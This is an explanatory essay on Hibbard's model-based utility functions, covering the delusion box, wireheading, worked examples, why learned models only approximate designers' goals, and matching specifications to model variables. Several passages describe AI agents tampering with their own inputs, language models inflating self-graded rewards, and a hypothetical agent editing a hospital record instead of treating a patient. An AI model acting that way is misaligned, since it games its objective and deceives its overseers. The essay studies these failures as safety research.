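# Utility functions defined over learned environment models, and why they only approximate what designers intend

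## Computing utility from a learned model instead of from observations

A model-based utility function gives an artificial agent a goal by scoring the state of its environment, as described by a model the agent learns from experience. More commonly, a utility function scores the agent's observations directly, for example through a reward signal that the agent receives as a sensor reading. Bill Hibbard (2012) proposed the model-based approach in *Model-based Utility Functions* for agents that must learn what their environment is like. Other researchers had just argued that an agent with an observation-based goal would do best by tampering with its own senses, and Hibbard wanted a goal that would give the agent no reason to do so.

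Ideally, an agent would compute utility from the actual state of the world, using a function that fully expresses what its designers intend (the ideal utility function). No agent has direct access to that state, so it has to use a substitute, such as a model of the world. Engineers routinely do this with models they program by hand. A self-driving car, for example, has a map, and its goal is a place on that map. Hibbard extends this approach to agents that learn their models. When a designer specifies the goal of such an agent, the model variables that the goal refers to don't exist yet.

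### Agents, histories and expected value

The framework divides the world into an agent and an environment. At each time step t, the agent takes an action a(t) and then receives an observation o(t), each from a finite set. Because the action comes first, the agent's latest observation when it picks a(t) is o(t−1). The interaction history h up to time t is the sequence a(1), o(1), …, a(t), o(t). Adding an action a to h gives ha, and adding the observation o that follows gives hao.

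A utility function u assigns each history a number between 0 and 1. Since the agent cannot be sure where an action will lead, it calculates the action's expected value by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Hibbard (2015) illustrates this in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* with a police robot that sees a gunman aim at a victim. Each of the two people may end up dead, wounded or unhurt, which makes nine outcomes, with utilities from 0 if both die to 1 if nobody is hit. With Hibbard's probabilities, the robot shoots the gunman because shooting has an expected value of 0.764 and holding fire has 0.36.

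Utility arrives at every step, and the agent tries to maximise the total over its whole future. To keep an endless total finite, the framework shrinks later utilities by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A utility of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts as γ³, which is 0.729 if γ is 0.9. Two equations then define the value v of a history:

v(h) = u(h) + γ · max over a of v(ha)

v(ha) = Σ over o of P(o | ha, q) · v(hao)

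Here q is the environment model, the program or probability distribution that the agent uses to predict observations from its actions. P(o | ha, q) is the probability that q assigns to observation o after history h and action a. The equations are defined in terms of each other. The value of a history is its present utility plus the discounted value of the best next action, and the value of an action is an average over the observations that might follow it. Computing these values is like looking ahead in chess, alternating between the agent's best move and the possible replies. The agent then takes the action with the highest v(ha).

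The reference point for agents of this kind is AIXI, a theoretical design by Marcus Hutter that no computer can run exactly. AIXI plans with a weighted mixture of all computable environments, in which simpler environments start with exponentially more weight (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). Its utility is a reward that comes with each observation. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend the theory to general utility functions of the history, and cite Hibbard's among the earlier suggestions. This extension requires the designer to decide what utility an incomplete history should have, because some programs in the mixture predict a finite stretch of history and then stop. Hibbard's construction avoids this problem because it uses a single model that always produces a next observation.

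### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what such agents do when they can edit their own inputs. They split the environment into an inner environment, which produces observations, and a "delusion box", which can transform each observation before it reaches the agent. Each of the agent's actions combines an ordinary action for the inner environment with a program d that the box uses to turn observations into other observations. Initially, d leaves observations unchanged.

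For a reinforcement-learning agent, utility is a reward between 0 and 1 that forms part of the observation. Such an agent can program the box to show it a reward of 1 for ever. It does not know beforehand that the box exists, so let P(DB) be the probability it gives to that, and let r̄, which is below 1, be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. With values scaled so that a constant maximal reward counts as 1, Ring and Orseau bound the two options like this:

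value with the box ≥ P(DB) · 1

value without the box ≤ P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) · 1

The bound for the honest option is generous because it assumes a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent still prefers the box once P(DB) exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If it expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work, it chooses the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it does so by the time it is about 91% sure. Exploration can push P(DB) as close to 1 as needed, so the agent eventually crosses the threshold. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent forms its predictions, so better prediction does not protect it.

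Agents without a reward signal mostly have the same problem. An agent whose goal is a pattern in its observations programs the box to display the pattern, which is quicker than bringing it about. An agent that gains utility by predicting its next observation programs the box to produce a predictable stream. The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, whose utility is higher for histories it considers improbable. The agent wrote the program that produces the box's output, so constant use of the box would keep it from learning more about the inner environment. Ring and Orseau suggest that this agent may therefore be the best suited to general intelligence. Hibbard objects that its utility function is very specialised, and he wants a remedy that works for the various purposes people will build agents for.

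Ring and Orseau call their reasoning "arguments" and do not claim full proofs. LessWrong credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with an earlier, similar argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, after experiments by Olds and Milner in the 1950s in which rats pressed a bar to send current into their own brains' reward centres. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers the delusion box an exact analogue of those experiments for reinforcement learners, and a natural extension of them to agents without a reward to stimulate.

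More recently, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) distinguishes the implemented reward, a function of the observation o, from the intended reward, a function of the hidden state s. Suppose that some action always produces the maximal observed reward of 1, in every state, while honest actions yield at most some r below 1. Then the tampering action beats any honest action by at least 1 − r, whatever the discount factor. This lemma depends heavily on its assumptions, and an agent rarely has a tampering action that is always available and never fails.

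Their experiment includes such an action. Two language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions and graded their own answers, and in one condition the grade was the reward. In that condition, Llama-3.1-8B's reward on one-sentence news summaries rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy was near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under outside grading. But the models also overrated their summaries when the reward ignored their grades. Their grades then exceeded the measured quality by about 0.55, compared with about 0.92 when the grade was the reward, so the incentive accounts for about 40% of the gap on that task.

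### From model to utility in four steps

Hibbard found his remedy by introspection. When his dogs are out of sight, he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges from his mental model, rather than from anything he currently sees or hears, that they are reasonably happy. If he watches a film in the evening, it takes over his observations, but he knows it is make-believe and does not revise his model of the real world to match. He wants the dogs to be well, so he has a motive to avoid delusions that would keep him from knowing how they are. With his definition of utility, he tries to give an artificial agent the same structure.

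The agent begins by learning a model. Given a history h, it looks for the program that best explains it:

λ(h) = the program q that maximises P(h | q) · ρ(q)

P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the observations in h when it receives the actions in h. The prior weight ρ(q) is 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length in bits, so each additional bit halves it. For the observations 1, 0, 1, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 gives a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, and a program that simulates a fair coin gives 0.125. If the fair-coin program is even one bit shorter, its prior weight is at least twice as large, so its product P(h | q)ρ(q) is larger. With a few hundred observations, four-fifths of them ones, the first program would have a much larger product despite its length.

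AIXI would keep both programs and weight them, but Hibbard's agent keeps only the best one, which must be stochastic, meaning that it includes chance steps. In his examples it is a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of rules that give the probabilities of each variable's values at one time step based on other variables at the same step or the one before. No known algorithm finds the best program in general, so a real agent would settle for a good one. While it learns, the agent follows a training utility function that motivates it to gather information. At some step M, it switches to its mature, model-based utility function. The designer can choose M in advance, or the agent can set it by checking how accurate its predictions have become.

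The agent must next connect the designers' goal to the model. The designers wrote the goal before the model existed, so they could only describe what they meant. Hibbard calls such a description a specification, which can contain text, images, sounds, tables of numbers or almost anything else. In one of his examples, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find something in q that fits the description of John Smith, and something about him that fits "healthy". Hibbard assumes that algorithms for this exist but does not describe them. If nothing in q fits, the agent fails or goes on exploring.

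Once the goal refers to variables in q, the agent can compute a utility. Those variables are hidden states, which the agent never observes as such, and z stands for a whole history of them. The matched goal assigns a utility u(h, z) to an interaction history together with a hidden history. Because q contains chance steps, many hidden histories may be compatible with what the agent has seen, and it averages over them:

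u(h) = Σ over z of P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

The agent computes the weights using Bayes' theorem. For each z, it multiplies the probability that q runs through z, given the agent's actions, by the probability that q would then output the observations in h. It then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

Finally, the agent puts this u(h) into the value equations and takes the action with the highest expected discounted sum. It plans in the same way as the agents that fall for the delusion box, and only the source of the utility is different. Utility now depends on actions as well as observations. Without that dependence, the agent could not work out that an action would blind it.

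Whether a designer can define a utility function over an environment model depends on what is known about the environment in advance, and Hibbard distinguishes three cases. In chess the environment is known completely, so the designer can program both the model and the utility function, without having to match the function to a learned model. People know too little about the physical world to write the model themselves, but enough to describe people, businesses or crop yields in terms that a learned model may contain. Hibbard's proposal is for this second case. In the third, the designer knows nothing about the environment, and a model-based utility function is impossible. Hibbard argues that reinforcement learning also requires prior knowledge, because a reward that accurately specifies what the agent ought to do is itself substantial knowledge about the environment. Defining a goal in terms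 of observations is no easier, because without any knowledge of the environment nobody can say which observations are good.

### A worked example

Hibbard tests the definition on an environment small enough to analyse by hand. Its state consists of three variables, s, r and v, each of which is either true or false. The agent receives two observation variables, o and p, and sets four action variables, a, b, c and d. The rules are:

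- s(t) = r(t−1) xor v(t−1) with probability 0.99, and the opposite value with probability 0.01
- r(t) = s(t−1)
- v(t) = r(t−1)
- o(t) = c(t) if b(t) is true, and s(t) if b(t) is false
- p(t) = d(t) if b(t) is true, and v(t) if b(t) is false

"Xor" gives true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The variable b turns a delusion box on and off. The agent sees the actual values of s and v when b is false, and whatever it has written into c and d when b is true. It never sees r. Utility is specified as 1 when the action variable a equals the environment variable that o and p do not show, and 0 otherwise, so the agent's task is to keep guessing r.

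The agent must first discover that r exists. With the box off and no random flips, the pair (o, p) repeats a cycle of seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four joint values, too few to track a position in that cycle. If the agent switches the box on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes as if nothing had interrupted it, so the position must be stored outside o and p. Explaining this takes at least three environment variables. Hibbard wrote a short program that tries all 1,458 combinations of rules and starting values in the simplest adequate form, which has one logical operation and two plain copies. Only the true rules reproduce the observed cycle. With a long enough training period, the agent is therefore very likely to learn the correct model, although a run of coincidences could still mislead it.

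In the learned model, the specification matches the copy of r, which Hibbard writes as r′. Let g be the probability, given the history, that r′(t) is true. Then u(h) equals g if the agent has set a to true and 1 − g if it has set a to false. If the agent has no information about r′, its utility is 0.5 whichever value it chooses. The more certain it can be that r′ is true or that it is false, the closer it can get to a utility of 1 by setting a to match.

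Neither o nor p appears in that utility, so the agent gains nothing by writing pleasant values into them. It also can't fool itself about r′ this way, because the learned model includes the rule for the box. An inference that uses this rule treats anything seen while b is true as the agent's own doing, with no information about s or v, so the box can only remove information. If the goal were instead "1 when o is true", the same agent would set b and c to true and collect 1 at every step, compared with an average of about one half from unaltered observations.

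In the 2015 book, Hibbard says that using the box lowers the fraction of time steps in which an agent estimates r correctly from 0.99 to 0.5. The first figure does not follow from his own equations, which set r(t) equal to s(t−1) with no noise. With the box off, o(t−1) is s(t−1), and the agent receives it before choosing a(t), so it knows r(t) for certain and earns 1 every time. The figure of 0.99 is the accuracy with which the agent could predict s(t), a different variable.

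Now let the agent switch the box on for a single step, say step 10:

| Time step | Box | Value to match | What the agent has to go on | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | off | s(8) | saw it at step 8 | 1 |
| 10 | on | s(9) | saw it at step 9 | 1 |
| 11 | off | s(10) | did not see it, predicts it from s(7) and s(8) | 0.99 |
| 12 | off | s(11) | saw it at step 11 | 1 |

The prediction at step 11 works because, unless a random flip occurs, s(10) is r(9) xor v(9), which are the earlier values s(8) and s(7). One blind step lowers the agent's accuracy to 0.99 at exactly one later step. This reduces expected utility by 0.01 with no offsetting gain, so the agent leaves the box alone. Hibbard's conclusion still holds after the correction. The correction does not affect the 2012 proof, because its claim is only that blindness makes later estimates less accurate.

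The longer the agent is blind, the less accurate its guesses become, because flips it has not seen affect the later ones. After a hundred consecutive blind steps, the next guess is right about 66% of the time. Accuracy keeps falling towards 0.5, the figure Hibbard gives for an agent that keeps the box on.

### A variable that the agent does observe

In the second example, the agent's goal depends on predicting a variable it can see. A single state variable s keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent sees s through o, which a box can overwrite, as in the first example. It earns 1 when its action variable at one step equals s at the next. Hibbard calculates that the agent predicts correctly on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, which gives 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.875. If the box is always on, the agent can only guess and gets 0.5.

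The figure of 0.875 assumes that the agent has seen the current value of s before it acts. In the framework, the agent acts first, so after each random draw it has to guess for two steps instead of one, and its average is 0.75, which is still above 0.5. A weaker point in the example is that Hibbard compares honest observation only with permanent use of the box. Once the agent has seen the new value of s, it also knows the next three values, and it could keep the box on for those three steps without losing utility. The utility function therefore gives it a reason to look only once every four steps.

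### How far the result reaches

Hibbard acknowledges that the same thing happens on a larger scale in a deterministic environment. Once the agent has an accurate model of a world without chance, it can compute everything that will happen, and further observation adds nothing to its utility. If the noise in the first example is set to zero, a blind step loses no utility, and a tie-breaking rule decides whether the agent looks. In the 2015 book, Hibbard replies that the universe is fundamentally stochastic and that no agent will ever predict it perfectly. This is a fair reply for the universe as a whole, but the incentive to observe comes only from uncertainty about the variables in the utility function, and some of those may be nearly predictable. The incentive can also be small. In the first example it is a hundredth of a unit of utility per blind step, so any side benefit of using the box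 that was worth more than this would outweigh it.

He also acknowledges that the 2012 paper offers two examples and no "proof that some broad class of agents do not self-delude". He does give a general reason to expect the same result elsewhere. An agent that maximises a model-based utility does better when it can estimate the relevant hidden states more precisely, so it has to keep its sensors working. This reason fits both examples, but it is less clear that it covers goals for which more precise estimates do not help the agent act better. A year later, Yampolskiy (2013) surveyed the proposed remedies in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* and still counted wireheading as an unsolved problem for self-improving agents above a certain level of capacity.

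Hibbard separately proves that the agent would not rewrite its utility function to get around it. The agent judges any rewrite by its current utility function, and by that standard a future self with other goals does no better than one with the present goals. The proof assumes that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain. It holds for both observation-based and model-based utility functions, so the agent would also keep a bad utility function.

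All of these results concern agents that maximise their expected value exactly. Trained agents may not do this, and Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, describes some that did much worse than the best available policy. His agents had artificial needs, earned a small reward for relieving them, and in some runs had an action that reset the needs immediately. The reward from relief could never exceed 0.75 in an episode, and on every layout he checked, some route that completed the task earned more than that in total. An ideal agent would use the reset once or twice and then do the task. Agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, completed a task that involved finding a key and opening a door in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action, and in 2 of 80 runs with it. With the reset available, their behaviour stayed close to random, so they seem to have learned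 very little rather than become addicted to the reset. His agents had no model-based utility function, but if training can miss the best policy by this much, a proof that the best policy avoids the delusion box is weak evidence about what a trained agent would do.

Both of Hibbard's examples also rely on the agent having learned the right model, at least for the variables that matter to its goal. In the book, Hibbard concedes that in practice a learned model is only an approximation, and therefore so is the utility computed from it.

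## Why the learned model, and so the utility, is only an approximation

Hibbard concedes at the end of his chapter on self-delusion that an agent's learned model is only approximate, because the agent has limited history to learn from and limited computing power to learn with. The utility function is defined over this model, so it is approximate too, and an agent that maximises it may do things its designers never intended.

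He also describes a gross error. A pistol lies on a table, and the agent's model represents it as a hair dryer, so the agent may shoot itself in the head while trying to dry its hair. The model is wrong about what the action will do, but the utility function isn't at fault, and dry hair may be exactly what the designers wanted. An agent that worked for an observed reward would also pull the trigger if it had the same model. Such errors can affect any agent that plans with a model.

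A model-based utility function can also give the wrong value because the model is wrong about the state being scored, or describes that state differently from the way the designers had in mind. The agent calculates the utility itself and, unlike an agent given a reward signal from outside its model, never receives a number to check it against.

### Where the error comes from

Hibbard names two sources of error, limited history and limited computing power. A third is that the true description of the environment may not be among the models the agent can consider.

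With a limited history, the agent can estimate probabilities only roughly. In Hibbard's three-variable world, it has to learn from the flips it sees that s follows its rule with probability 0.99. In 100 steps it sees one flip on average, and the standard error of its estimate is about 0.01, so a model with 0.98 fits almost as well. After 10,000 steps the standard error is about 0.001, so 0.98 is ten standard errors from the true value. Hibbard points out that the preference for short programs helps a little, because 99/100 is shorter to write down than other numbers very close to it.

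An agent with a short history can also infer rules that don't exist. If the agent has seen three flips and sets its action variable a to true half the time, there is a one in eight chance that a was true at all three. In that case, it may learn a model in which s depends on a, although a has no effect on s. The pistol is a harder case, because the agent most needs to avoid the observation that would correct its model.

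Computing power limits the agent even when the data are fixed. In the 2012 paper, Hibbard wrote that there was no known algorithm for finding λ(h), the program that best explains a history h, because any of infinitely many coincidences might favour some odd program. Later that year, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard proved that an exhaustive search finds it. The proof starts with the crudest program that fits h, a table that lists the recorded observations and outputs them in order. If the table is n bits long, its score P(h | q) · ρ(q) is 1 × 2^(−n), because it reproduces h with certainty. Any program longer than n bits scores lower, because its prior weight is below 2^(−n) and it produces h with a probability of at most 1. The best program is therefore at most n bits long, and the agent can find it by scoring the finitely many programs within that length.

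The search works only if every candidate finishes its calculation, so Hibbard restricts the models to "finite stochastic loop programs". These have a fixed amount of memory and a source of random numbers. They contain no functions that call themselves, and the number of times each loop repeats is set before it begins. With unrestricted programs, such as those in AIXI's mixture, no general method can determine whether a candidate will ever produce its next output.

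An exhaustive search is finite but infeasible, because its running time grows exponentially with the length of the history. In the three-variable world, each observation contains two bits, so a table for 100 steps is at least 200 bits long. There are about 3 × 10^60 strings of up to 200 bits, and even 100 steps are too few to estimate the flip rate. A real agent has to use a faster method, which examines only a tiny fraction of the candidates and may miss the best one.

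Hibbard suggests narrowing the search by adding built-in functions to the programming language, such as functions for known physical, biological or economic processes. A program's length includes the call to such a function but not its definition, so programs that use these functions are shorter and get more prior weight. Even with the right model, the agent has to average its utility over all the hidden histories that fit its observations. For large models, Hibbard proposes averaging over a random sample of these histories instead. Halving the sampling error takes about four times as many samples.

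The third source of error is the set of models itself. Hibbard argues that his programs can in principle describe the universe exactly, because the universe is finite. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that the observable universe can hold at most 10^120 bits of information, and Hibbard raises this limit to 10^124 bits so that it will remain valid for a trillion years. A program with that much memory could represent every possible state of the universe.

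But the agent is part of this universe and has only a small share of its bits, so it could not run such a program. It has to use a coarser description, such as one in terms of people and buildings rather than particles. A coarse description may predict very well, but many are possible, and the designers have to state their goal in terms of whichever one the agent learns.

### What more data achieves

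If the true program is among the candidates and the agent can search them all, the only remaining problem is a shortage of data. Hibbard asks when the best program λ(h) will be the true program q that generates the history. A false program can score best by chance, because an environment with random steps sometimes produces a misleading history.

His first result limits how likely this luck is. For a fixed sequence of actions, the probabilities that a rival program q′ gives to all possible histories of a given length add up to 1. Multiplying each probability by the ratio of prior weights, ρ(q′)/ρ(q), gives products that add up to that ratio. The rival beats the true program q only on histories where this product is larger than the probability that q gives, so the total probability of those histories under q is at most ρ(q′)/ρ(q). A rival that is ten bits longer than the true program has at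 most one chance in 1,024 of winning, however long the history.

The prior weights of all programs add up to at most 1. It follows that for any ε above zero, there is a finite set of programs such that the chance of a winner from outside the set is below ε (Hibbard's Proposition 4.2). This set may have to be extremely large, though. The argument guarantees a chance below ε only if the programs outside the set have a total prior weight of less than ε · 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the length of the true program in bits. If the true program is 1,000 bits long, 2^(−|q|) alone is less than 10^(−301).

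Additional data can then eliminate rivals within the set. According to Proposition 4.3, the probability that a rival q′ is chosen over the true model q falls to zero as the history grows if some statistic separates the two. This statistic is a function f of the history whose mean converges to one value when q generates the history and to a different value when q′ does, and whose standard deviation shrinks to zero in both cases.

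For example, suppose the true program outputs 1 with probability 0.8, and the rival is a fair coin whose program is one bit shorter. Let f be the proportion of ones in 10,000 observations. Under the truth, f has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.004. Under the rival, it has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.005. The midpoint between the means, 0.65, is at least 30 standard deviations from each, so by Chebyshev's inequality, f falls that far from its mean with probability at most 1/30², or 1/900. The rival starts with twice the prior weight, so the proof bounds its chance of winning by (1 + 2)/900, or about 0.3%. The real chance is far smaller, but any bound that goes to zero is enough for the proof.

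If the agent's data can eliminate every rival in the finite set this way, the probability that λ(h) is the true program converges to 1. Hibbard notes that this can fail. For example, an environment might toss a coin once at the start, then run machine A forever if it lands heads and machine B forever if it lands tails. Any one history shows only one of the machines. A program for that machine alone would normally be shorter than the true program, and it gives the history twice the probability, so the agent selects it however long it watches.

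To exclude such cases, Hibbard restricts the models to programs with a "unique essential communicating class". Such a program has exactly one set of states that it eventually enters and never leaves, and in which every state can be reached from every other. For these programs, the long-run frequency of any finite sequence of actions and observations converges, so it can serve as the statistic f. The only alternatives to the true model that remain are those that match it in all of these frequencies. Hibbard concludes that the learned and true models "will behave very similarly", which is a weaker claim than saying they will be the same program.

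The averages in these proofs also assume that the agent chooses its actions uniformly at random, which an agent with a goal doesn't do. If it never switched on the delusion box in the three-variable world, it would never find out what the box does. In the physical world, there are many actions that no designer would want an agent to try at random, such as pulling the trigger of an unidentified object.

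The convergence is also far too slow to matter for a complete model of the universe. With 10^124 bits, the universe has up to 2^(10^124) possible states. Hibbard takes the Planck time, roughly 10^(−43) seconds, as the shortest time step, and a trillion years contain fewer than 10^63 such steps. The universe will visit only a tiny fraction of its possible states in that time, so the frequencies that the proof relies on won't settle. He therefore calls any convergence to the true model "purely theoretical". An agent can still quickly learn a good deal about pistols, but a model of pistols isn't the true program of the universe, so the two propositions don't apply to it.

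### Identical predictions, opposite utility

Both propositions compare programs by the probabilities they give to observations, but two programs may agree on all these probabilities and still have different hidden states. Hibbard mentions, as a complication for his convergence argument, that λ(h) will never be the true program if a shorter program makes exactly the same predictions. Which of the two programs is learned doesn't matter for an agent that only wants to predict, but it can change the utility that an agent computes from hidden states.

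His three-variable world can illustrate this, although he doesn't use it for the purpose. There the agent has to set a to match r, the one variable it can't see. Now replace r with its opposite, n, which is true whenever r is false, and adjust the rules to compensate:

- s(t) = the opposite of n(t−1) xor v(t−1) with probability 0.99, and n(t−1) xor v(t−1) itself with probability 0.01
- n(t) = not s(t−1)
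- v(t) = not n(t−1)

The rules for the two observation variables and the delusion box stay the same. In this second model, s and v take the same values with the same probabilities as in the first. The two models therefore predict the same observations for every sequence of actions, so the agent could not distinguish them by any experiment.

Suppose the designers meant r, and the agent has learned the second model. The specification asks for the variable that the agent can't see, and in this model that variable is n. At each step, the agent works out n from the value of s it saw one step earlier and sets a to match. Part of the normal seven-step cycle then looks like this:

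| Time step | Observed s and v | r | n | Agent sets a to | Utility computed | Utility intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | false, false | true | false | false | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | true, true | false | true | true | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | true, false | true | false | false | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | true, true | true | false | false | 1 | 0 |

The agent computes a utility of 1 at every step but scores 0 by the designers' standard, where random guessing would have averaged 0.5. Like Hibbard's original agent, it leaves the delusion box off because it needs an accurate view of s, in this case to get r wrong every time.

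More data can't help. By Bayes' theorem, the odds between two models q₁ and q₂ after a history h are

P(q₁ | h) / P(q₂ | h) = [P(h | q₁) / P(h | q₂)] · [ρ(q₁) / ρ(q₂)]

The two models make identical predictions, so the first ratio on the right is 1 for every history, and the odds always equal the ratio of the prior weights. In the language Hibbard uses for this world, a negation makes a rule longer, and the model with n needs two more negations than the model with r. If each negation adds three bits, the model with r is 64 times as probable as the model with n, both before the agent has seen anything and after a billion steps.

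Hibbard's agent keeps only the best program, so it learns the model with r and gets the utility right. This happens only because Hibbard wrote the rules of the world in the same language that the agent uses for its models, so the shortest program has the variable he had in mind. If the language's simplest operation instead copied a variable and inverted it, a plain copy would take two inversions. The model with n would then be shorter, and the agent would learn it, even though the world was the same. Built-in functions can also change which model the agent learns, because they affect which programs are short.

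In earlier work on measuring machine intelligence, which the book recounts, Hibbard examined a measure that adds up an agent's performance over all computable environments and gives more weight to those with short programs. He proved that for any single environment, some choice of reference machine (the counterpart of the programming language here) makes the agent's total score depend almost entirely on that environment.

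An agent that kept both models, as AIXI would, and averaged over them at odds of 64 to 1 would still set a to match r. It would compute a utility of 64/65, or about 0.985, at every step. Unlike a utility of 1, this accounts for the agent's uncertainty about which model is right, but it would never change with experience because the odds would stay the same.

A more careful specification could have asked for the variable that repeats the previous value of s. The agent could then have found the right answer in either model, since the opposite of n fits that description in the second model. This works because r has a simple, exact relation to something the agent observes, and the designers knew that relation. To specify a person's health in the same way, they would have to know how health shows up in the agent's observations and describe it well enough to exclude everything else that looks the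 same.

The example also shows a weakness in one of Hibbard's safeguards. For the design he develops later in the book, Hibbard suggests not starting the agent that acts in the world until its estimated errors fall below a threshold. An agent can estimate its prediction errors by comparing its predictions with what happened. But the models with r and n would do equally well on any such test, so the threshold does not protect against choosing the wrong one.

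### Whether the gap can close

When he introduces that design, Hibbard says a model-based utility function "must be an approximation". This is surely right for the physical world, where all three sources of error are present, but it is too strong as a general statement.

Chess is the clearest exception, because the agent doesn't have to learn its model. The position in the program's memory is the position that the goal refers to, so if checkmate is worth 1, the program can compute that utility without error. It still has to estimate the value of most moves, because there are too many continuations to examine, but any error is in those values and not in the utility. The exception assumes that the agent can only move pieces. Hibbard describes a chess machine that faces a stronger machine and decides to smash it. For an agent that can do this, the environment includes more than the board, and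 a complete model of the board leaves out most of what the designers care about.

A learned model can also give an exact utility. Once the agent in the three-variable world has learned the true rules in Hibbard's own language, its variable for the hidden state corresponds exactly to r. A model doesn't have to be right about everything. In Hibbard's second example, the agent has to predict a variable it can see, and he asks that the model be accurate only about that variable. Similarly, a utility function that depends on one person's health can be exact even if the model is badly wrong about the moons of Jupiter, as long as the error doesn't spread to anything that affects the person.

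An approximate model usually gives an approximate utility, but a flawed model can give the right utility, and a model that predicts perfectly can give the opposite of the right one. More data will improve the estimate of 0.99, but it has no effect on the choice between r and n, where the error is as large as it can be. The word "approximation" suggests a small error that shrinks as the agent learns, so it fits only the estimate.

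Hibbard makes the utility depend only on predictions when he designs an agent to serve human values. The agent questions the simulated people in its model, rather than looking for a variable that stands for well-being, and each of them replies with a number between 0 and 1. These exchanges use the same actions and observations as the agent's conversations with real people, so each reply is a predicted observation. Two models that predict the same observations for every sequence of actions will also predict the same replies, so a reversal like the one with n can't occur.

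This gives some support to Hibbard's claim that, with more computing power and longer interaction with people, such a computation can approximate human values "to an arbitrary degree of accuracy". Within the limits of his two propositions, the predicted replies should become more accurate as data accumulate. But a reply is only what a person would say about a situation, and people may be mistaken about their own or fail to notice what is wrong with it. Hibbard also saw that the agent could raise the ratings by altering the people who give them, so he changed the design to use replies from people as they are now. The agent shows them a simulation of the future and asks them to rate it, so a harm that doesn't show up in the simulation will not lower the score.

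## Matching the designers' description to structures in the model

The designers write their specification before the agent has a model, so the agent has to match the two later. For the goal of keeping John Smith healthy, the specification might contain his name and address, some photographs and a medical definition of health.

Hibbard points to research on recognising people and objects instead of giving a matching algorithm, but that research covers only part of the task. A recognition program takes an image and returns a label, whereas the matching algorithm must take a description and return a variable from an unlabelled program that the agent found by search. Recognition could still help, because the agent could use its model to generate the images expected for each candidate variable and compare them with the photographs, but health is hard to judge from a photograph.

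He formally requires only that the algorithm always finish, even if it finds nothing. The agent can then compute its utility in a finite number of steps, but the proof does not cover whether the match is right.

### One match, none, several or the wrong one

The agent may find nothing in its model that fits the designers' description. The model might describe John Smith's town through totals, such as the number of people in hospital, and have no variable for any one person.

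The algorithm may also find several structures that fit the description. The name "John Smith" fits many people, and even a specification that seemed precise can be ambiguous. Suppose Hibbard's three-variable world had a fourth variable, w, which held the value of r for one step before v copied it. The specification describes a variable that the agent can't see, and now both r and w fit. If the algorithm gives each of them half the weight, the agent gets a utility of 1 by matching both when they are equal. When they differ, the agent matches exactly one of them whatever it does, so either action has a utility of 0.5 and the agent has no reason to prefer the variable that the designers meant.

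A single match can also be wrong. A hospital keeps a record of John Smith's health under his name, and a model of the town could include that record as a variable. The record may fit a written description better than his body does. If the agent matches the description to the record, and he falls ill while the record still lists him as healthy, the agent computes a utility of 1 although the ideal utility is 0. This difference between the utility the agent gives to a model state and the ideal utility of the world state it represents is a matching error. The agent would try to keep an accurate view of the record, but might change the entry instead of treating the patient.

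If the algorithm finds no match or too many matches, it can report this, and the designers can program the agent to respond, for example by stopping to ask. But the algorithm can't detect a wrong match, because the agent has nothing to compare it with.

Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the world to write specifications flexible enough to fit whatever the agent learns. A looser description is less likely to match no structure at all, but more likely to match several or the wrong one. Even a correct match may not last, because an agent in the physical world keeps learning, and Hibbard notes that its goal may come to refer to different structures as its model changes.

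### Carrying a utility function into a new model

A model's ontology is the set of objects and variables it uses to describe the world. If an agent replaces its model with one that has a different ontology, the new model may not contain the things the agent's goal refers to. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. In the solution he proposes, the programmers build a first model that they understand and give each of its states a utility, and a procedure then translates these utilities to other models.

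De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each state determines the probabilities of what the agent observes. The translation uses a map φ from the new model back to the old one. For each new state j, φ gives a probability φ(i | j) to each old state i. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it maps to:

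u₁(j) = Σ over i of φ(i | j) · u₀(i)

A good map should depend on how the two models behave, whatever names their states have. If the models are nearly the same, it should pair their states nearly one to one. To find such a map, de Blanc adds a second one, ψ, from old states to new. (He writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse.) He then chooses both maps to minimise this quantity:

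Σ over x of D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψ T₀ˣ φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀ φ) + Σ over x of D(T₀ˣ ‖ φ T₁ˣ ψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ ψ)

T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are tables of the probabilities with which action x leads from one state to another in the old and new models. A₀ and A₁ give the probabilities of each observation in each state. Read from right to left, the product ψ T₀ˣ φ translates a new state into the old model, applies action x there, and translates the result back. The sums over x measure how well each model predicts the other's behaviour through this kind of translation, and the remaining terms measure whether corresponding states give similar observation probabilities. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each state, it sums p · log(p/p̂) over the possible outcomes, where p is the direct probability and p̂ the translated one, and it is zero when the two agree. De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each observation term,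 which makes the tables the wrong sizes to multiply, so the terms above follow his description in words.

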